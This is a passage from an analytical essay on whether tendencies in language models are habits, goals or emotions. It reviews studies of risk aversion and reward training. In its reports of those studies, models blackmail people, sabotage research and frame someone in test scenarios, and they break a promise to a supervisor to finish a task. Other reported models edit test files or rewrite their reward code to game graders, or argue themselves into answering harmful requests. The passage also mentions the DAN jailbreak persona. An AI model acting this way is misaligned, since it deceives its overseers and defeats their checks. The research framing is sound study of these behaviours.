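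Dhoot and colleagues changed the form of their questions in four ways. They placed the choice within a longer task, had the model act through a software tool, replaced numerical probabilities with words such as "likely", or asked it to decide what share of a budget to stake. A fifth test offered gambles that the target agent should accept. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the average score on the four tests that call for caution, and the second is how often the model accepted the gambles in the fifth.

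| Model | Untrained | Worked answers | Worked answers with ties | Character training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55% / 100% | 55% / 86% | 57% / 100% | 90% / 97% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28% / 100% | 46% / 100% | 50% / 81% | 95% / 98% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 47% / 100% | 85% / 100% | 83% / 100% | 77% / 59% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% / 100% | 63% / 100% | 83% / 100% | 75% / 0% |

Both figures matter, because a model that always gambles gets a perfect second score, and one that always plays safe can get a high first score. The character-trained Qwen models did well on both. They scored 90% and 95% on the first measure, while the Qwen models trained by the other three methods scored 46% to 57%. On Gemma, learning from worked answers was at least as good as character training, as long as the larger model's training included ties.

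The budget test shows most clearly what some models failed to learn. On a typical question, the target agent would stake 13% of the budget. The larger Qwen model, after training on worked answers, typically staked all of it in a reply only nine tokens (words or pieces of words) long. It kept the closing phrase of its training answers but dropped the reasoning. The untrained model usually staked everything too, so training had not made the model reckless, but its caution did not appear without the menu. The two character-trained Qwen models typically staked 16%, in replies thousands of tokens long.

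The smaller Qwen model trained on pairs of answers got a misleadingly good score on this test. It counted as correctly cautious on 73% of the questions, but its typical answer was just "50%". The researchers matched each answer to the nearest of three shares of the budget: the correct one, a far more cautious one, and the whole budget. The correct share ranged from 8% to 69%, so a model that answered "50%" every time would have received full marks.

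The larger Gemma model failed in the opposite way after character training. It made the cautious choice every time in the first three formats, but it staked nothing in the budget test and turned down all 64 good gambles, though its teacher had accepted them all. The student learned the teacher's caution but not how to tell which risks are worth taking, much like the postman who flinches at any loud bang.

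Neither method reliably produces sensitivity to value. Character training produced it in the Qwen models, and worked answers produced it to a fair degree in the smaller Gemma model. The comparison slightly favours character training, because the researchers used the best of twelve constitutions for each model but ran each rival method only once. A better test would offer the same gamble against a rising series of sure amounts and find where each model switches to the sure amount. A model that switched near $38 for the coin flip, and at the right points for other gambles, would be weighing the amounts.

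The same two character-trained Qwen models made the cautious choice only 54% and 39% of the time on the original menus. Unlike the other tests, those menus came with instructions to think briefly and return only a label. The models may need room to write out the calculation.

### "I am risk-averse" and "Whenever..."

Six of the constitutions described the character in identity statements, beginning with "I am risk-averse". The other six expressed the same traits as conditional rules, such as what to do "whenever a decision touches the resources under my control". On the original menus, the larger Gemma model made the cautious choice 80% of the time on average after training on identity statements and 57% after training on rules. In the other three models, the rate was 4 to 6 percentage points higher after training on identity statements. The wording made almost no difference when the constitution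 was in the model's context, so it seems to affect how well a trait carries over into the weights.

Dhoot and colleagues suggest that "I am risk-averse" is evidence about what kind of character the model is playing, whereas a rule is tied to the situation it describes. A model has been trained on a lot of text about cautious people and can infer what else such a character would do. The rules resemble habits in the narrow sense, with a cue and a response, but the response here was to weigh the options and accept a good bet. A model that followed the rules perfectly would be as sensitive to value as one that lived up to the identity statements. The result therefore shows which wording works better in training, but it doesn't show that rules produce habits.

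Training on identity statements also changed how a model described itself, sometimes more than it changed the model's choices. The larger Qwen model answered yes-or-no questions about whether it would say, for example, that it preferred government bonds to shares with a higher expected return. It gave the risk-averse answer about 95% of the time after training on identity statements and 66% after training on rules. Its rates of cautious choice on the menus were much closer, at 34% and 30%. The model usually took the gamble despite describing itself as cautious, whereas Ryle's skater said the ice was safe but kept to the edge.

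### Demonstrations and reasons

Anthropic faced a similar problem when it tried to stop its models from blackmailing people in scenarios like the one with Alex. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting a similar temptation. Across three test scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

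They then produced new examples by instructing the assistant to consider its values, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant behaved as well as before but explained why more often. Training on the best set of these examples reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. A much smaller set worked about as well, even though its examples showed a user facing the dilemma and the assistant only giving advice. Claude had rewritten each reply in that set to fit its constitution more closely. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%.

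Demonstrations show a model what to do in a situation, while reasons also identify what is good or bad about doing it, and the model can look for those features in situations that seem quite different. This would explain why training on advice to users changed what the model did when it was tempted itself. But Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why some of their methods work, and the replies with better reasoning may also have been better in other ways.

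Some of the good behaviour still depended on cues. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on imitations of the test scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the newer methods.

A tendency can spread to new situations through reasons without being emotional. A passenger who is afraid of flying understands why the flight is safe and sweats anyway, so a tendency that changes readily with explanations looks more like a considered policy than a phobia. The comparison is imperfect because training a model on explanations changes its weights rather than just giving it information.

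### Caution without fear

The character-trained Qwen models were cautious in formats that were not in their training. A habit tied to one menu of options would not explain this, but a skill, belief or policy could, since those also carry over to new situations. An actuary can price insurance against earthquakes, shipwrecks and football injuries without being afraid of any of them. The Qwen models resemble the actuary, since under their constitutions they are supposed to write out the calculation before choosing. They are also supposed to state the choice "calmly, without anxiety, regret, or drama", so if the training worked as intended, it produced a character who is cautious but not afraid.

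The degree of caution is also adjustable by design. The constitutions describe the 0.01 in the formula as "a setting rather than a fixed fact about me", which the model should change if its developers ask. This makes the caution more like the mountaineer's footwork, which he can use or withhold, than like a fear, which nobody can adjust on request.

Fear also tends to make harm seem more likely, whereas risk aversion concerns how someone responds to a given likelihood. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) separates the two by measuring how a model's decisions depend on the risk it perceives. Most of the gambles in Dhoot's tests stated the probabilities, so they show little about perception. The questions that described probabilities in words, such as "unlikely", could show more. If training had made "unlikely" losses seem more likely to the model, its caution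 would resemble fear in that respect.

The evidence for coordination, the third mark, is mixed. On separate questions about rewards, all four models became more likely to choose an immediate reward over a later one after training in caution. In the larger Qwen model, this preference rose from 33% to 72% on average. About half of that rise may be unrelated to caution, because training the same model to be the keeper of a small-town mineral collection raised the preference to 53%. In the larger Gemma model, training in caution raised the preference from 7% to 26%, while training it as the mineral keeper did not raise it. Some of the effect therefore probably does come from caution. Fear isn't needed to explain it, since an agent that gains little from extra money has little reason to wait for more.

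Other responses that might accompany fear did not follow. The models became more inclined to preserve themselves in some cases and less in others, and they almost never accepted an offer to leave an unpleasant conversation. The larger Gemma model became much more careful with its own computing time but no more careful with human lives. The constitutions had asked for caution only about the model's own resources, so this difference does not mean the training failed, but it makes the caution look like a policy with a defined scope.

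Broader effects would not show that a model has an emotional disposition either. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that such training changed whether models stated a need, whether they expected bad treatment and how much they claimed in a negotiation. These effects are more varied than those in Dhoot's models, and closer to the father's behaviour after the crash. But as the title suggests, a belief could produce them. Someone who calmly believes that others will treat him badly may also ask for less.

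Looking inside the models would be more direct. Researchers could check whether a vector for fear becomes more active when a cautious model reads about a possible loss, then subtract the vector and see whether the model starts to gamble. They would need to repeat this on several models, because *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) steered four models towards fear and found that the effect on how they weighed probabilities varied between models. If a model stayed just as cautious without the vector, it would be more like the woman who insures her house than the man who fears dogs.

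## Models trained by reward: response to a cue or to an outcome

Dhoot's models learned caution from worked answers or a description of a character. Reinforcement learning needs only a grader, an automatic process that scores the model's answers. A rat learns to press a lever from rewards in much the same way, but this similarity doesn't show that reward can only give a model habits.

### From the training rule to a habit

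Suppose a model gets 1 point for a program that passes its tests and 0 for one that fails. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, each attempt changes the model's weights w by

Δw = η (r − r̄) ∇ log p(answer | prompt)

Here r is the score, r̄ is the average score of similar attempts, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The last term is the direction of weight change that makes this answer more likely. If 40% of attempts pass, a pass moves the weights towards its answer with a strength of 0.6, and a failure moves them away with a strength of 0.4. The formula has no term for what the model was aiming at or what a pass is now worth. It seems only to tie an answer to a prompt, which is how a habit forms.

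How a model acquires a tendency doesn't determine what kind of tendency it is, so training by reward doesn't show that a model has only habits. Adams and Dickinson's rats learned to press a lever from rewards alone, yet they pressed less once they no longer wanted the food, so their pressing wasn't just a habit. The training formula strengthens whatever computation produced the successful answer. If the model succeeded by working out what the tests would check, training strengthens that process.

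*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game, but that learned to run right instead. As long as running right led to the coin, a tendency to run right and a tendency to seek the coin earned the same reward, so the reward could not favour either.

A model might earn reward by editing a test that it cannot pass. It may have learned a response to a cue, so that an error message leads it to open the test file, or it may have learned a goal, so that it edits the test because it expects the edit to raise its score. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) quotes a simple example of the first kind, an AI that runs a grabbing routine whenever its trash detector becomes active near the centre of its view.

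A third possibility is that training has strengthened a character the model knows from text, such as a programmer who cuts corners. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* mostly uses "motivations" to mean the internal features a model uses to simulate such characters. Schulz and Scheuber describe a case where researchers rewarded a reasoning model for giving incorrect advice. Its written reasoning then named characters such as DAN more often. DAN is a persona people invented to make models drop their safety rules.

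### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can test whether a model is responding to a cue or pursuing a goal by changing what it believes about its grader while keeping the task the same. Højmark and colleagues did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which had not included safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of a version on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed an AI acting on it, so the copies had no such behavior to imitate.

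In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming task. A version from late in the training run broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned from documents that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time if the documents had said that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it learned from either set of documents, so most of the difference came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty.

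A larger experiment used documents that set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law over harmless matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 kinds of programming task, later versions of the model sided with the grader more, though on some tasks the rise was small or uncertain. The results changed comparatively little over the run when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, so the later versions had not just become better at absorbing documents.

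A habit in the narrow sense is a difficult explanation for this. A habit of breaking promises whenever a task is blocked should have persisted with both sets of documents, because the cue in the test was the same. The result also suggests that rewarding one trick can teach something broader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had used reward to train a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that cheated by editing test files. The documents never mentioned this trick, but the cheating version followed the grader's taste in programming style far more than the original did. Swapping the grader's preferences changed the cheating version's choices by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The same comparison in Kimi K2.5 gave 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

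The o3 results come from a single training run. vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a failure to replicate is ambiguous, because the documents may need a lot of adjustment before they affect a new model. The failure still counts against any claim that reward training always produces a preference for the grader.

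Where the effect does appear, it suggests a goal rather than an emotion. A salesman who changes his pitch when the company changes its bonus scheme wants the bonus, and we need not assume that he fears the scheme or is proud of it. The late version of o3 likewise changed its behaviour when a different action could earn a higher score. An emotion about the grader should also affect responses that don't improve the score, but these experiments were not designed to look for such responses.

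### Why varied training may favour a goal

The rise in o3 may be partly because paying attention to the grader is useful in almost every task. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues propose a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of training, more varied environments favour strategies that work across them, such as seeking reward.

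Suppose each round of training in a particular environment multiplies the odds of a trick that works only there by 1.5. A round in any environment multiplies the odds of a general strategy, working out what the grader will reward, by 1.2. After ten rounds in a single environment, the odds of the trick have grown about 58-fold and those of the general strategy about 6-fold. If the ten rounds are instead spread over ten environments, each with its own trick, the odds of each trick grow only 1.5-fold, while those of the general strategy still grow about 6-fold. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which reward-seeking reasoning could start out very rare and still dominate if training was varied enough.

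The variety of tasks used in training is another reason to doubt the comparison with habit. The rats that stopped responding to devaluation had practised one action in one box for a long time, whereas developers often train a model on many different tasks. A response tied to one cue is of little use in most of those tasks.

Reward can also spread traits that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) keeps track of such traits with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. If training simply copied attempts in proportion to their reward r, the average level of a trait z would change by

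Δz̄ = Cov(r, z) / r̄

Suppose 20% of a model's attempts at difficult programs involve desperate reasoning. Suppose also that these attempts pass 70% of the time, because they involve cheating more often, while the others pass 45% of the time. The average pass rate is then 50%, the covariance between desperation and passing is 0.04, and the share of desperate attempts rises by 0.04/0.5, from 20% to 28%, in one round of training. Nobody has shown that desperation spreads this way. But since steering Claude towards desperation makes it cheat more, a grader that rewards cheating might strengthen desperation too. A trait that resembles an emotion could then spread because it helps the model reach a goal, even though the trait itself isn't the goal.

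### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

Reward may conflict with a character that a model has already learned. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on constitutions with five rules, including ones to avoid harm and never game an evaluation. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, and penalised it for answering the same requests when they were written in ordinary words.

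Without character training, gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% of new requests in mathematical form before the reward training and 82% after 60 steps. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then and had roughly caught up after 120 steps. Character training without the rule against harm slowed the change about as much, so the delay did not depend on that rule. Including reasons for the rules in the constitution also made little difference. Kutasov and colleagues had found that reasons helped good behaviour carry over to new situations, but here they did not protect it from a reward for the opposite.

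The models' learned behavior looks like a habit in one way, because it depended on a cue. In the original model, harmful answers became much more common when the request was in mathematical form but hardly more common when it was in plain words. The researchers had built this dependence into the rewards, so it does not show that training by reward naturally makes behavior depend on cues.

The reasoning the models wrote before answering is harder to reconcile with a simple habit. In 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued that their rules did not apply, for example because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did so in 34% of its harmful answers. Khursheed and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model argues for a conclusion it is already inclined to reach.

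Such arguments may play no part in producing the answer. A man who has given up smoking might reach for a cigarette out of habit and then decide that smoking at parties doesn't count. Reminding the models of their constitution did not bring the rate of harmful answers close to its earlier level, which suggests that the rules no longer had much influence on the decision. But people also make excuses for things they badly want to do, so the excuses alone are not enough to tell whether a habit or a goal produced the answer.

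Some effects of character training persisted. In a separate experiment, researchers rewarded models for cheating on programming tasks. The character-trained models learned to cheat, but they still cheated less than the original model on short written tasks unlike those in training. A model can apparently keep its trained character in one kind of situation and act against it in another where that was rewarded. Testing it in only one kind of situation may therefore reveal only one of these behaviors.

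### Making a machine's reward worthless

The documents about o3's grader changed which behaviour earned a high score, but not whether a high score was worth having. On Balleine and Dezfouli's definition, a goal-directed action has to respond to both kinds of change. A model could have learned to do whatever its grader rewards so thoroughly that it would carry on even if nobody used the scores. Such a model would fail a devaluation test even though it closely tracked what the grader rewarded.

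Schulz and Scheuber propose such a test for machines. Researchers would reward an AI agent for giving certain responses to certain cues, training one copy briefly and an identical copy for much longer. They would then make one outcome worthless by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that the outcome no longer counts. Finally, they would present the cues again without feedback, as in the tests on rats.

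The proposal is meant to help explain compulsive behaviour in people. Weak goal-directed control and excess habit lead to different predictions about an agent that goes on responding:

| Test | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| Compare brief and long training | The agent ignores the devaluation about equally after both | The agent ignores the devaluation only after long training |
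| Test which response earns which outcome | The agent knows less | The agent's knowledge is intact |
| Silence the pathway from cue to response | The agent still ignores the devaluation | The agent becomes sensitive to the devaluation again |

Nobody has yet run this experiment. Schulz and Scheuber put most weight on silencing the pathway, because a language model has been trained on text about habits and might produce the expected behaviour for that reason. Silencing changes the agent internally while the text stays the same. Silencing a pathway is difficult because current models rarely have separate pathways for habits and goals that researchers can isolate.

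As with the rats that worked for pellets, such a test could show that the agent was pursuing a goal, but not that it had an emotion.

### States that no text describes

Schulz and Scheuber also distinguish the ways a state can get into a machine. A state comes from description when the input names or shows it, as when a machine reads a story about an ambush before answering an anxiety questionnaire. It comes from consequences when the results of the machine's own actions, such as rewards or tool failures, produce it and no text describes it. It comes from perturbation when experimenters directly change the machine's weights or internal activity.

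Fears that people learn in different ways can look alike on one test and differ on another. The psychologists Olsson and Phelps taught three groups to fear a face. One group received shocks after seeing it, another watched somebody else receive them, and a third was only told that shocks would follow. All three groups sweated more when they saw the face. When it appeared too briefly to notice, only the people who had received or watched the shocks responded.

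Schulz and Scheuber examined 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or produced comparable states in them. Twenty-two used description alone, and only six used consequences alone. Four of those six used agents that had never learned from text, and the other two used language models. In one of these two, by Denison and colleagues, models trained on tasks with exploitable rewards occasionally went on to rewrite a mock-up of the code that calculated their reward. The other was Schulz's experiment on helplessness.

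None of the studies of machines trained on text tested whether the machine was merely continuing the text in the expected way. Two language models coded the studies for this audit without a human check, but they agreed on the type of state in 41 of the 43 studies. The searches probably missed some machine-learning studies that do not use psychiatric terms, so states produced by consequences may be somewhat less rare than the count suggests.

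### Sixteen pairs of copies

Schulz's experiment follows one that Seligman and Maier ran with dogs in 1967. They gave pairs of dogs the same electric shocks. One dog could end each shock by pressing a panel with its head, while its partner's panel did nothing. The next day, the dogs could escape shocks by jumping a low barrier. The dogs that had been able to end their shocks learned to do this, but most of their partners did not. Seligman and Maier called this learned helplessness, and thought the partners had learned that nothing they did mattered. They later concluded that passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, and that the dogs with working panels had learned to overcome it.

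Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, trained 16 pairs of identical copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. Both copies in each pair trained on the same sequences of button presses, in the same order, and received the same number of rewards. For one copy, rewards always followed the sequence "B, then A"; for the other, they followed sequences at random. Both copies then learned a new task with different buttons. In all 16 pairs, the copy whose rewards had depended on the button presses learned faster, with an average lead of 8.67 percentage points over the early part of training.

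The difference lasted in the weights, and neither copy had been given a description of helplessness. In a related experiment, where the copies chose their own answers, Schulz added reference copies that learned nothing from rewards in the first game. Copies with random rewards later learned about as fast as these reference copies, while copies with control learned faster than both. This was hardly helplessness, since control had mostly helped and lacking it had done little harm. The explanation may also be simpler than control, since consistent rewards, unlike random ones, push the weights in one direction.

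The experiment lacks a control that Schulz and Scheuber call a told copy, an untrained copy of the model that has an account of the training history in its context during the test. If the told copy showed the same advantage, the experiment could not distinguish the effect of the rewards from the effect of a description. If it did not, training had probably added something, provided the copy could use such an account in another task. That condition matters because a model as small as Schulz's may be unable to use the account at all.

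Even with this control, the result would fall well short of showing an emotional disposition. Schulz measured only one kind of manifestation, the speed of learning, and the difference in speed does not seem to be about anything. It does resemble a dormant fear in one way, because the copies' answers before the new task did not show which would learn it faster.

### An experiment that could show fear

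Suppose an AI agent does office work in many simulated companies, and one file server it uses sometimes deletes the agent's work. The agent loses points when this happens, but no text describes the server as dangerous or the agent as worried. After training, researchers start fresh conversations in which the server appears.

If the agent has a habit, it may copy its files whenever it sees the server's name, even when the files no longer matter. If it is pursuing points, it should copy the files that affect its score and stop when they no longer do. Fear of the server should vary with the danger, easing if someone locks the server against deletions and returning if the lock fails. The fear should also persist to some degree when the agent can't copy anything and has no points to lose, because the server is just as dangerous.

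The agent's other responses would provide further evidence, especially those that training never rewarded. It might turn down work involving the server, read an ambiguous message as a sign of trouble, or return to the subject several tasks later and then gradually drop it. If subtracting a single vector for fear weakened all these responses and left the agent's general abilities intact, a common state would explain them better than separate habits would.

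The researchers should train another copy with the same number of deletions spread at random across all the servers. If it became just as wary of the server in question, the training would have produced general caution rather than fear of that server. They would also need a copy instructed to play a nervous office worker, to test whether playing a familiar character could explain the whole pattern. If a copy that had been told about the server behaved like the trained agent, the question would remain open, because people can also come to fear something after a warning.
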